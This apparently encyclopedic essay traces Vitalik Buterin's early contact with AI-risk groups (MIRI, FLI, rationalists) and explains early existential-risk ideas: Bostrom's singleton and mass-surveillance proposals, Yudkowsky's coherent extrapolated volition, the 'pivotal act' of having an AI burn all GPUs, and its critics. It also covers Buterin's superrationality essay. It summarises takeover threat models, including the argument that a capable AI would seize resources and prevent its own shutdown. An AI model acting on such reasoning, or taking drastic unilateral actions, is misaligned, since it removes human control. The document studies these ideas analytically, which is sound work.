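# Vitalik Buterin and AI-risk thinking before 2023

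## Buterin and the AI-risk groups he met

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-Canadian programmer and writer who co-founded Ethereum, the most valuable cryptocurrency network after Bitcoin. He has also given large sums to organizations that study the dangers of artificial intelligence. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Another is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. In May 2021 Buterin gave away a windfall of joke cryptocurrencies, and the Wikipedia article *Vitalik Buterin* puts FLI's share at $665 million. Both organizations worry about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes.

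In November 2023 Buterin published an essay proposing d/acc, a program that calls for faster work on defensive, decentralized and democratic technologies. He accepted that a takeover could happen, but rejected a recurring proposal in the early writing on the subject that one body should control advanced AI and keep it from everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making body at the top a singleton. Michael Nielsen (2023) wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay combined ideas "often thought to be in tension". What Buterin already believed when he met these groups partly explains why he came to share their fear but reject that proposal.

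### Buterin up to 2015

Buterin was born on 31 January 1994 in Kolomna, a town near Moscow, and was six when his parents emigrated to Canada in search of better work. At thirteen he read *Ending Aging*, a book by the longevity advocate Aubrey de Grey, and became a lasting supporter of research on extending life. When he was seventeen, his father, a computer scientist, told him about Bitcoin. He had little money to buy coins, so he searched forums for work that paid in them. As he recalled in *Vitalik Buterin Fights the Dragon-Tyrant*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, he found a blogger who offered five bitcoins an article, then worth about four dollars. When the blog ran short of money, Buterin posted only the first paragraph of each article and withheld the rest until readers sent enough bitcoin. Later in 2011, a Romanian enthusiast, Mihai Alisie, recruited him to help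 start *Bitcoin Magazine*.

His politics formed in the same years. He told The Seen and the Unseen that he read the standard libertarian canon, including *Human Action* and *Atlas Shrugged*, along with some left-libertarian writing and the nineteenth-century debate between Bastiat and Proudhon. He named no writer on AI, though he did not present the list as complete. He has also told a comic story about his distrust of central control, in which the company behind *World of Warcraft* weakened his favourite character and he cried himself to sleep over "what horrors centralized services can bring".

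Buterin spent eight months at the University of Waterloo, where he was a research assistant to the cryptographer Ian Goldberg. A placement at Ripple, a blockchain company, fell through over a US visa, and on 5 June 2013 he took a one-way bus to New Hampshire to begin a tour of Bitcoin communities. He stayed with libertarians there, then in an abandoned factory in Catalonia that a left-anarchist group had taken over, and then with developers in Israel building financial tools on Bitcoin. Ethereum came out of his attempts to make those tools simpler and more powerful.

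Buterin wrote the Ethereum white paper in San Francisco in November 2013, according to the media scholar Nathan Schneider's notes in *Proof of Stake* (2022), a collection of Buterin's essays. He expected fifty people to explain why the idea could not work, but none did. On 26 January 2014 he presented it at a Bitcoin conference in Miami, and he decided not to return to university because the response was so large. That year he received a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant from the investor Peter Thiel's program for young people who leave college to build something. An advance sale of Ethereum's currency, ether, raised over $18 million in bitcoin, and the network went live in 2015.

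### Blockchains, smart contracts and DAOs

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, with copies kept on many computers. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods*, explain how Bitcoin's works. The owner of some coins signs a transfer with a cryptographic key. About every ten minutes, the network gathers new transfers into a block, checks that each sender has the coins, and attaches the block to the earlier ones. Computers compete to add each block by solving a hard mathematical problem, and the winner earns new coins. To spend the same coins twice, someone would need more than half of the network's computing power. Buterin's field became cryptoeconomics, the design of systems like this that use cryptography and financial incentives to get strangers to follow shared rules.

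Bitcoin uses its blockchain for money, while Ethereum's also stores programs called smart contracts, which can hold funds and release them when preset conditions are met. For instance, players in a betting pool can send their stakes to a smart contract that pays the winner, without needing a bookmaker. People can also use Ethereum to issue their own currencies for any purpose, and thousands did.

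A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is an organization whose rules run as public code on a blockchain. *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, a long report in Harper's (2015) on the technology subcultures of San Francisco and New York, gives the hypothetical example of a mutual-aid society. Its members pay into a contract that pays out to anyone who is injured or out of work under the agreed conditions, and they vote on whom to admit. Jonathan Mohan, a volunteer for Ethereum, described a stranger kind of DAO at a New York meetup in February 2014. It was a program that sells a service and earns enough to cover its costs, so it can run indefinitely with no one in charge.

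### The groups worried about AI

The rationalist community gathers around the forum LessWrong and blogs such as Slate Star Codex. Its central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who left school before high school. In 2006 he began a long series of blog posts on cognitive bias, probability, physics and the design of safe AI, which became the Sequences when LessWrong opened in 2009. In 2010 he started publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Harry is a scientist as well as a wizard. A quarter of the 1,636 people who answered LessWrong's 2013 survey had found the site through the novel. Respondents ranked "unfriendly" AI third among the catastrophes most likely to kill at least nine in ten people by 2100, behind an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse.

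MIRI is older than the forum. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the stated mission of creating a friendly, self-improving AI. Yudkowsky concluded only in the following years that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute then spent a decade on essays, conferences and recruitment before turning to mathematical research in 2013. As one reason for urgency, a speaker in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) said that the quickest way to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning, which looks nothing like a system designed for safety from the ground up. By 2015 MIRI was publishing on decision theory and on how a machine should reason about mathematical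 facts it cannot yet prove. It had not given up on building a friendly AI. Yudkowsky told Harper's in 2013 that the task was to solve the problems of a stable and beneficial self-improving AI, "and then you want to build one."

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several colleagues founded FLI in 2014. Unlike MIRI, which did mathematics, FLI brought people together. In 2015 the two organizations held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico that drew mainstream researchers' attention to the subject.

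Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how money and work can do the most good, took its name around 2011. Its best-known founder is the philosopher William MacAskill. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill* introduces him as a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which asks people to give at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, and of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The movement had not settled on AI as a priority when Buterin was launching Ethereum. In an edited email exchange from early 2014, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) argued over how much weight to give the far future. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, admitted that he and his colleagues had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" on the question because he found his own view hard to put into words. Open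 Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, first gave MIRI money in 2016.

Until then, MIRI relied on a few wealthy donors. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) named Thiel as the largest and Tallinn as the third largest.

### The argument for worrying

These groups share an interest in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument that AI poses such a risk is that a machine will pursue the goal its makers wrote down, which may differ from the one they intended. If the machine can improve its own design, it may become more capable than its makers before they notice the difference. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so a sufficiently capable system would have reason to take control even if it bore people no ill will. In 2003, Bostrom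 illustrated this with a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which eventually takes apart human bodies for their atoms.

Whether one system can do this alone depends on how fast AIs grow. Buterin made this point in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose each system's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, and one system starts 10 percent ahead of another. When the smaller system has doubled, the larger is 22 percent ahead, and when the smaller has grown tenfold, the larger is eleven times its size. In the worst case, somebody makes a sudden leap and uses it to find the remaining improvements before anyone else can respond.

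Harper's reported in 2015 that AI researchers had no consensus that an intelligence explosion was possible, rather than a spread of weaker and more limited systems. It also reported no consensus that a heroic team of rationalists would be the best defense if an explosion occurred.

### The first documented contact

The earliest evidence that Buterin knew these ideas comes from the same article. Its reporter met him at Harvard on the first day of spring 2014, just after he had spoken at a conference on payment systems. Buterin, then twenty, had already read through the Sequences. In October 2013 he had read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which he called "a really good book". His contact with these ideas therefore consisted of reading and went back at least to the month before the Ethereum white paper. The article doesn't say when he read the Sequences, but they lead the reader by stages to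 Yudkowsky's theory of friendly AI, so he had very probably met the takeover argument by spring 2014. It is much less clear whether the argument had convinced him.

His recorded remarks on dangerous AI from that winter are jokes. He closed the Miami presentation with a reference to Skynet, the machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films that turns on its makers. Schneider, introducing Buterin's essays in 2022, heard a warning in it, but by then he knew about the later gifts. At Harvard, Buterin called Skynet "a fun joke" and put on mirrored sunglasses for the reporter's photograph. The jokes are also weak evidence of indifference, because the argument in the Sequences doesn't require a malevolent machine, and a reader can laugh at Skynet and still take the paperclips seriously. Other people around Ethereum had also made the connection to Skynet. At the February meetup, a young man asked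 Mohan how much "Skynet risk" there was in DAOs. Mohan expected DAOs to multiply and then buy one another up for profit, doubted that it would go as far as Skynet, and suggested adding a line to the code: "If Skynet then exit."

Buterin was more forthcoming about power, describing himself to Harper's as a libertarian and a cautious anarcho-capitalist. He said DAOs were a way to make power structures modular, so that they disappear once people no longer want them. When the reporter called it naive to expect mathematics and markets to solve politics, he answered that the real naivety was trusting corruptible people and opaque institutions with concentrated power. The interview is the first to show him as a reader of Yudkowsky, and it also shows the distrust of central control that he would bring to the AI question nine years later. By his own account, he had done the libertarian reading behind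 that distrust before the interview.

There is more evidence of common acquaintances than of meetings. Thiel paid for Buterin's fellowship and was MIRI's largest donor, and at least one Thiel Fellow attended a 2013 workshop of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organization close to MIRI that teaches reasoning skills. But Buterin had read the novel before he won the fellowship, and nothing shows that Thiel's circle introduced him to anybody at MIRI. The first known link to Tallinn is in Buterin's *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (2016), which opens by thanking him for "early feedback and comments". Buterin has also mentioned a friend from Toronto, Jeff Coleman, who was very enthusiastic about the unorthodox decision theories popular on LessWrong, but Buterin did not say when they began to discuss them. Buterin appeared on a futurist podcast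 in 2014, in Singularity Weblog's *Vitalik Buterin*, but AI is not on the published list of topics, which runs from how Ethereum differs from Bitcoin to the sale of ether.

No known document shows Buterin meeting Yudkowsky, visiting MIRI or dealing with FLI before 2015. He was in San Francisco in November 2013, across the bay from MIRI's office, so a visit was possible. It is also not known when he discovered effective altruism. He told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that he had learned of it "from somewhere", and that most people found it online, through either the movement's own websites or Slate Star Codex. In the same interview he called himself "more of an outsider" who found it hard to judge which projects, including AI risk research, deserved money. When asked, he said he did not know Paul Christiano, by then a prominent AI safety researcher.

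The later contact falls into these episodes:

- 2015: an essay on superrationality and DAOs
- July 2016: an essay on cryptoeconomics and existential risk
- 2017 to 2021: gifts to MIRI
- 2017 to 2022: interviews and essays on effective altruism and coordination
- May 2021: the meme-coin gifts, with FLI among the recipients
- November 2023: the d/acc essay
- After the 2021 gift: FLI's use of the money, and Buterin's break with it

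## The case for a single controlling power in early existential-risk thought

Bostrom and Yudkowsky did much to shape the concerns about AI that Buterin read about when he was young. When they asked what it would take to survive AI, both repeatedly returned to the idea of a single power strong enough to stop everyone else. They published their reservations along with the idea, and several people close to them rejected it.

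### What one power could do

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described a singleton as having a body at the top that could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart.

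The term "singleton" covers more than world government. Bostrom also counted a moral code whose followers must favor one another and which spreads until everyone benefits from joining. Such a world would need no ruler. A singleton could also let people pursue their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, or enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

All these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and everyone ends up worse off. In an arms race, for instance, each state arms because the others do, and none can safely stop alone. A higher authority could forbid the weapons and check that nobody built them. It could also stop a scramble for the resources of space, or prevent the first group with a superintelligence from using it to rob everyone else.

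Bostrom also worried about slower damage. If minds that never rest or play earned more than other minds and spent the money on copies of themselves, the others would dwindle even if nobody wanted that. A singleton could change the rules so that giving up rest and play no longer brought an advantage.

Bostrom openly acknowledged the danger of a singleton. When one state among many goes bad, its people can leave, its neighbors can overtake it, and better-run countries can serve as models for reform. None of these remedies is available if the whole world has one government, and surveillance and mind control might even keep a bad singleton in place forever.

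He still thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, since human organization had already grown from bands to nation states and international bodies. He added, three years before Bitcoin, that wider use of cryptography might make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong central control.

### Whose wishes it would serve

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) set out what he would want a superintelligent machine to do. He thought his institute, which later became MIRI, would have to finish a friendly AI before anyone else threw together a self-improving AI with no safe goal. He ruled out giving the machine a short list of moral principles, because human psychology has hundreds of drives and the machine would override any that the list omitted. It might, for example, take away people's liberty to keep them safe. He also denied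 that the programmers had any right to impose their own morality, since they were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more votes than anyone else.

The machine would instead work out humanity's volition, meaning what humanity would choose if it knew the facts. In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Although Fred's decision is box A, his volition is box B.

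Yudkowsky wanted an AI to model the minds of everyone alive and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would then act where these wishes agreed. It would consider how strong and clear a wish was as well as how many people shared it, so a firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60 percent. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

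Yudkowsky thought this would also give rival builders less to fight over. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build a safe AI and humble enough to fear a mistake, and asked what they would want an atheist American to do in their place. They would not want him to trust his current opinions, and he would never agree to follow theirs. Their best advice would be to consult what all of humanity would want on reflection, and they should then take that advice themselves.

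The machine's rule was supposed to be temporary. It would first find out what humanity wanted in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. Until the launch, the programmers could stop the project but not steer its results. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome.

One correspondent, who said he supposed he was "a pure libertarian", objected that the system could coerce people. Yudkowsky replied that building libertarianism into the machine would mean imposing it on humankind. He argued that a collective process could later decide to leave everyone alone, but a system built from the start on separate individual wishes could never change its own ground rules. He admitted that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, and that he saw no way to rule this out without, in effect, taking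 over the world himself.

Yudkowsky's answer deals with the programmers' opinions better than with their power. Everyone else would still have to trust a small team to build the machine it had described and to give up control at the end. Yudkowsky did not treat the design as settled, and he called the essay "already obsolete" before he had finished it.

### How one project could get ahead

The plan depends on a careful team finishing before any careless one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined how large a lead a project might gain. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely.

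Whether anyone gains such a lead depends largely on how long an AI takes to climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far the front-runner is ahead of the next project. A leader with a one-year head start will finish a month-long climb before the runner-up starts, but if the climb takes ten years, the two will advance almost side by side and neither can dictate to the other. Bostrom thought it improbable that the climb would take decades.

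The holder of a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not take over the world. Bostrom replied that human leaders dislike large gambles and struggle to make big organizations act together, while an AI might have neither limitation. So the same lead that would let a careful team protect everyone would let a careless team's AI take over.

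### Binding everyone

If nobody pulls that far ahead, many people may hold a dangerous technology at once. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) covers that situation for technology in general. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

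Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and among billions of people there would be hundreds who wanted to blow up a city.

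Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups inside their borders, nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have widely varying motives. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

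Disaster can happen even if nobody wants it. In a note on AI, Bostrom described a leading developer who must choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. He also imagined that "some clever cryptoeconomic mechanism design" could make criminal enterprises much easier to expand. This makes Buterin's own field a possible source of what Bostrom called black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

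Bostrom considered four possible solutions. He thought stopping technological development everywhere would itself be a catastrophe. Improving people's motives would achieve little, because with some technologies a single person's misuse might be enough to cause disaster. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce that kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. That left policing good enough to intercept almost any individual or small group in time, and global governance strong enough to bind states.

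Bostrom described an extreme version of the policing. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would monitor the feed, and officers would step in when it flagged something suspicious. He calculated that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, supplying everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would then make every state take part, including those that valued privacy too highly to do so willingly. Either an international institution or a superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency could do this.

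Waiting until the danger was obvious might not work, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger could spread a deadly recipe within days. Bostrom therefore considered building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. He conceded that this could make oppression more likely. As a safeguard, he suggested requiring permission from several independent parties before the system could operate, with cryptography helping to enforce the rule.

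Bostrom argued that only much stronger policing and global governance would offer general protection, and that the case for them grows with the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. But he did not say that governments should adopt these measures. He called the truth of the hypothesis an open question and did not judge whether the benefits of surveillance outweighed its harms. A commenter under *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complained that his critics often miss these qualifications.

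### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky doubted that governments or companies would agree to stop in time. He proposed a pivotal act, one large action that stops others from building dangerous AI. The usual version runs as follows:

1. A research group builds the first AI with broad, human-level abilities or better. Rivals are close behind, and Yudkowsky gave the world between three months and two years before too many of them had the means to destroy it.
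2. The group makes its AI reliable enough to do one particular job without killing everybody.
3. The AI does the job. Yudkowsky's stock example was to burn all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems.
4. The rivals cannot continue, and humanity gains time to decide what a more powerful AI should be for.

An AI with one limited task is supposed to be easier to make safe than one that governs the world. The machine Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 would have had to interpret the wishes of billions of people and choose its own successor, so a mistake could shape the whole future. An AI with one task doesn't need a complete account of what is good, and its makers can restrict what it works on and switch it off afterwards. MIRI based the plan it published in 2017 on a similar idea.

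An AI with a limited job would still be powerful. In 2022 Yudkowsky insisted that no weak pivotal act exists, because if a harmless system could stop every other AI project, people could probably do it already with the tools they have. The mathematician Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, quoted the passage with approval, and in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he took the argument as a reason not to let any single group attempt such an act.

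Destroying chips once would not be enough for long, because factories could make new ones. The group would also have to keep watch or disable the factories. For as long as that lasted, it would hold much of the power that Bostrom attributed to a singleton, even if it did not govern in other ways.

### The shared argument and its critics

These proposals differ over who would hold power and for how long, but most of the reasoning behind them fits one pattern:

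1. One failure can be fatal. A single AI that escapes control could cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. This is an empirical claim about what AI will be able to do.
2. The leader can pull away. The first project to reach a certain level can outgrow all the others together. This is an empirical claim about how fast AI improves and how easily rivals copy it.
3. Rivals race. Without enforcement, at least one of them will take risks that the others refuse. This is an empirical claim about companies and states.
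4. Defense by many separate actors will not hold. Once somebody builds a dangerous AI, the rest of the world cannot contain it. This is also empirical, and the early texts often leave it unstated.
5. Therefore one actor must get ahead and stop the others, or some authority must bind them all.

The conclusion also needs a judgment about values, that the danger from so much concentrated power is worth accepting.

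The total risk of catastrophe depends on the number of developers. If ten developers each run an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 40 percent in the first year and 92 percent over five years. A single developer running the same annual risk would have a 23 percent chance of catastrophe over five years, and with no rivals it could spend more time on safety.

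The two remedies in the conclusion, however, depend on different facts. A laboratory can carry out a pivotal act only if one project can get well ahead of the others. The case for global governance holds even if none can, but if one project can get ahead quickly, governance may come too late.

Bostrom's best evidence that rivals will not restrain themselves is the Cold War. Both superpowers knew they might be annihilated, and giving up most of their weapons would have made them safer and saved more than ten trillion dollars. Instead they amassed as many as 70,000 warheads, and decades of negotiation removed only part of the danger. But Bostrom also noted that only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly thanks to treaties, and that governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. States managed both without a world government. Such cooperation is slow and incomplete.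 It may be enough for many dangers, but it would not be if a single holdout could kill everyone.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the claim that a leader could get far ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky had published many of his early essays on Hanson's blog, and they debated the question there in 2008. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small improvements spread across firms that copy and buy from one another. He thought it very unlikely that one small team could improve faster than everyone else combined. He did not oppose every argument for a singleton, since Bostrom had used one of his models to show how a race to colonize space might waste its resources. But when Bostrom's later argument appeared, Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance.

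Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there would be a single leader. In a 2019 report for Bostrom's institute at Oxford, he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part. Some of these services would help develop better AI, so improvement could speed up across a whole industry while people chose what to build. No single machine would need to have goals or own the results.

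If Drexler is right, AI could exceed human ability at almost every task without any one system being able to take over. Some danger would remain, because a government could combine the services into weapons, and companies have commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals over long periods.

Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, accepted more of the argument but rejected its conclusion. He agreed that badly aligned AI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them probably will. He denied that the first group with a safe AI should therefore attack the others. Well before that point, he argued, a laboratory would probably have developed abilities that outsiders had thought impossible. It could demonstrate them to influential people with no stake in the race, who could help bring in regulation.

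Critch thought that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act did harm. A laboratory that plans to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate sabotage, and they are likely to distrust outsiders and eventually one another. The plan leaks when staff change jobs. Competitors then fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they hurry to build advanced AI first, and the plan would worsen the race it was meant to end. Critch offered no data for this chain of events, but at least a dozen people he knew had seriously advocated such acts to him.

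Critch wanted humanity to be able to disable the hardware of a runaway AI, but he objected to AI developers taking on that job. He sketched a more secure internet with a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI, with different states and companies each building a part.

In a reply in the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be honest about how frightening such plans are. Critch's proposal would spread control more widely, but it leaves those questions open, and somebody would still have to decide which AI counted as rogue.

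Other critics dismissed pivotal acts because heroic interventions rarely settle complicated problems. A defender in the discussion of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* answered that people can't tell from such a rule when a case is the exception. This fairly answers the general objection but doesn't show that AI is the exception. Showing that would require evidence about how fast AI improves and how well others can defend themselves.

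### Protection without a controller

Bostrom had also published a strategy that needs no one in charge. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he returned to it in 2019. Bostrom argued that the order of inventions matters even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible. Ideally, a defense should arrive before the weapon it guards against, or as soon as possible afterwards.

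Researchers, funders and legislators can act on this in their own work. Bostrom, for instance, advised against research on using lasers to enrich uranium because it could make nuclear weapons easier to produce. He favored better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better air filters.

He did not think this would be enough. It can buy time, but it offers no lasting solution where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where attackers keep the advantage even after both sides have developed every technology they can. Rivalry also makes it hard to slow a technology down, since a scientist who abandons a dangerous project achieves little if someone else takes it up. Speeding up protection is easier to do alone, because an air filter works whatever one's rivals do. In 2023, Buterin would take up the question of how far such defenses could go without a central authority.

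## Two essays joining blockchain design to AI safety, 2015 and 2016

Bostrom valued a singleton because it could make rivals cooperate. In January 2015 and July 2016, Buterin published essays on another way to get good behavior from people who have reason to misbehave, by binding them with rules that run as public code. He borrowed ideas from the rationalist community for both essays, but only the second is about AI safety. In the first, a dangerous AI appears only as a player in a game.

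In a blog post of 31 December 2014 about the rival camps in cryptocurrency, Buterin had already advised developers to "reach out to LessWrong more". A reader reported this on the forum, under the title *Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin mentions LessWrong, discusses the various camps and ideologies*, and took his point to be that developers knew too little computer science and game theory. The response was lukewarm. One reader asked why people on the forum should want to help, and much of the thread was a dispute about whether a blockchain can be secure without mining. Three weeks later Buterin published the first essay.

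### A prisoner's dilemma with paperclips

In *Superrationality and DAOs*, Buterin (2015) began by asking why an organization would put its rules on a public blockchain, where competitors can watch its every move while hiding their own. His answer starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

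He took his version from Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce S only by working with an AI from another dimension, which wants it for making paperclips and cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. Each side gets one chance to seize extra S for itself, but doing so destroys some of it. The two have never met before and never will again, so neither can build a reputation or take revenge.

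| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips |
| AI defects | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

If the AI cooperates, humans save three billion people by defecting and two billion by cooperating. If the AI defects, they save one billion by defecting and nobody by cooperating. The AI can reason the same way about paperclips. Both therefore defect, and a billion people die who would have lived if both had cooperated.

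Yudkowsky invented the story because he thought the usual one, about two criminals in separate cells, misled people. Readers feel some sympathy for the other prisoner and look for a way to cooperate, although they are supposed to be selfish. Hardly anyone feels that way about paperclips. A commenter who taught game theory objected that the numbers in a payoff table should already include any concern for the other player. Another worked out that the dilemma disappears if both players value each other's gains as highly as their own. When a reader concluded that humanity should defect, Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said he would.

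Yudkowsky (2010) gave his full reason two years later in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which treated a decision as the output of a computation that may also be running somewhere else. If two players run the same computation, one can't defect while the other cooperates, so each should choose as if choosing for both. He presented this as a formal version of "superrationality", an idea of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *Sanity and Survival*, Hofstadter (1985) had asked how sane people would behave when personal greed conflicts with the good of the group.

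Buterin used the paperclip story and Hofstadter's word, but he took the main argument from David Friedman, an economist known for defending anarcho-capitalism.

### Leaky people and public code

Friedman observed that people's faces and manner reveal some of what they are thinking, and that their mental capacity is limited. An honest person can simply act, but someone who only pretends to be honest has to work out both what would be profitable and how an honest person would look, feel and behave. Most people are bad at doing both at once, so real honesty may earn more than pretending, even for someone who cares only about money. People can also train themselves to be honest out of habit.

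Buterin restated this in a programmer's terms. Humans are "leaky agents", who expose bits of their source code in everything they do. Two people who can read each other to some extent can therefore follow what he called a virtuous strategy:

1. Try to find out whether the other party is virtuous.
2. If so, cooperate.
3. If not, defect.

Two virtuous people who meet will cooperate and collect the higher reward. When one of them meets a cheat, both defect, and the virtuous person does no worse than the cheat. Buterin concluded that virtue never does worse than its absence and often does better, and he called this the essence of superrationality. His version requires less than Hofstadter's, because the two parties don't have to reason alike as long as they can recognize each other. Buterin thought human cultures already worked partly in this way, citing the old advice not to trust a man who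 doesn't drink. The main weakness was that sociopaths can appear friendly while planning to cheat.

Big organizations leak less than individuals do. A company's marketing department can make it look friendly while knowing nothing about what the rest of the company is doing. Customers who buy its cheap goods may unknowingly be paying for a factory abroad to dump toxic waste in a river. People also leak less online, which Buterin gave as one reason cryptocurrency had so many scams. He also saw this as an argument against moving all economic life onto the internet, as crypto-anarchists wanted to do. Less than a year earlier, he had described himself to Harper's as a cautious anarcho-capitalist, and this argument gave a reason for that caution.

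A DAO's decision-making process, by contrast, is fully visible because anyone can read its code. Outsiders can't read its members' minds, but programmers can write the code to pursue one objective whoever the members are. Buterin's example was futarchy, Hanson's proposal for government by betting market. People vote on a measurable goal and use the market odds to choose the policy most likely to achieve it. A futarchy that maximizes the average human lifespan would act very differently from one that maximizes paperclips, even with the same people running both. Buterin argued that such an organization's "mind" would be incapable of cheating.

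When Buterin wrote, no decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) existed, and Ethereum was still six months from launch. He expected the first DAOs to do simple jobs such as gambling or file storage. They could adjust a few of their settings but would depend on possibly untrustworthy outsiders for upgrades. To make deals with one another, DAOs would need a way of reaching open-ended decisions, such as voting or futarchy.

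### How accurate the reading has to be

Buterin assumed that people can read one another "to some degree of accuracy", but his claim that virtue never loses does not account for their mistakes. His own example can easily be extended to include them. The human payoffs in the paperclip table are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose a share *v* of the population follows the virtuous strategy, everyone else always defects, and partners meet at random. Each virtuous agent reads its partner correctly with probability *q*, and agents' errors are independent of one another.

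When two virtuous agents meet, both read correctly with probability *q*² and earn 2 each. One agent misreads and defects while the other cooperates with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which earns the defector 3. Both misread with probability (1 − *q*)² and earn 1. These add up to an average of 1 + *q*. A virtuous agent who meets a constant defector earns 1 after a correct reading and 0 after a mistake, for an average of *q*. Over the whole population, the virtuous agent expects

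*v*(1 + *q*) + (1 − *v*)*q* = *v* + *q*.

A constant defector earns 1 from nearly everybody, and 3 from each virtuous agent who misreads it, so it expects

1 + 2*v*(1 − *q*).

Virtue pays at least as well as constant defection only if

*q* ≥ (1 + *v*) / (1 + 2*v*).

| Share of virtuous agents | Accuracy at which virtue breaks even |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 25% | about 0.83 |
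| 10% | about 0.92 |
| 1% | about 0.99 |

If half the population is virtuous and accuracy is 0.6, a virtuous agent's expected payoff is 1.1 and a cheat's is 1.4. Buterin's claim is therefore true if agents read each other perfectly, but not if they do it poorly. Virtuous agents have to read others more accurately when there are fewer of them, because they seldom meet anyone worth cooperating with and lose out whenever a cheat fools them, so a habit of virtue would be hard to start in a population of cheats.

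The same arithmetic shows why DAOs could be useful. If public code raised accuracy to 0.99, agents would benefit from acting virtuously once about one in a hundred did so, and a few open organizations could profit by dealing with one another long before the rest of the economy joined in. This depends on whether people who can read a program also understand what it will do.

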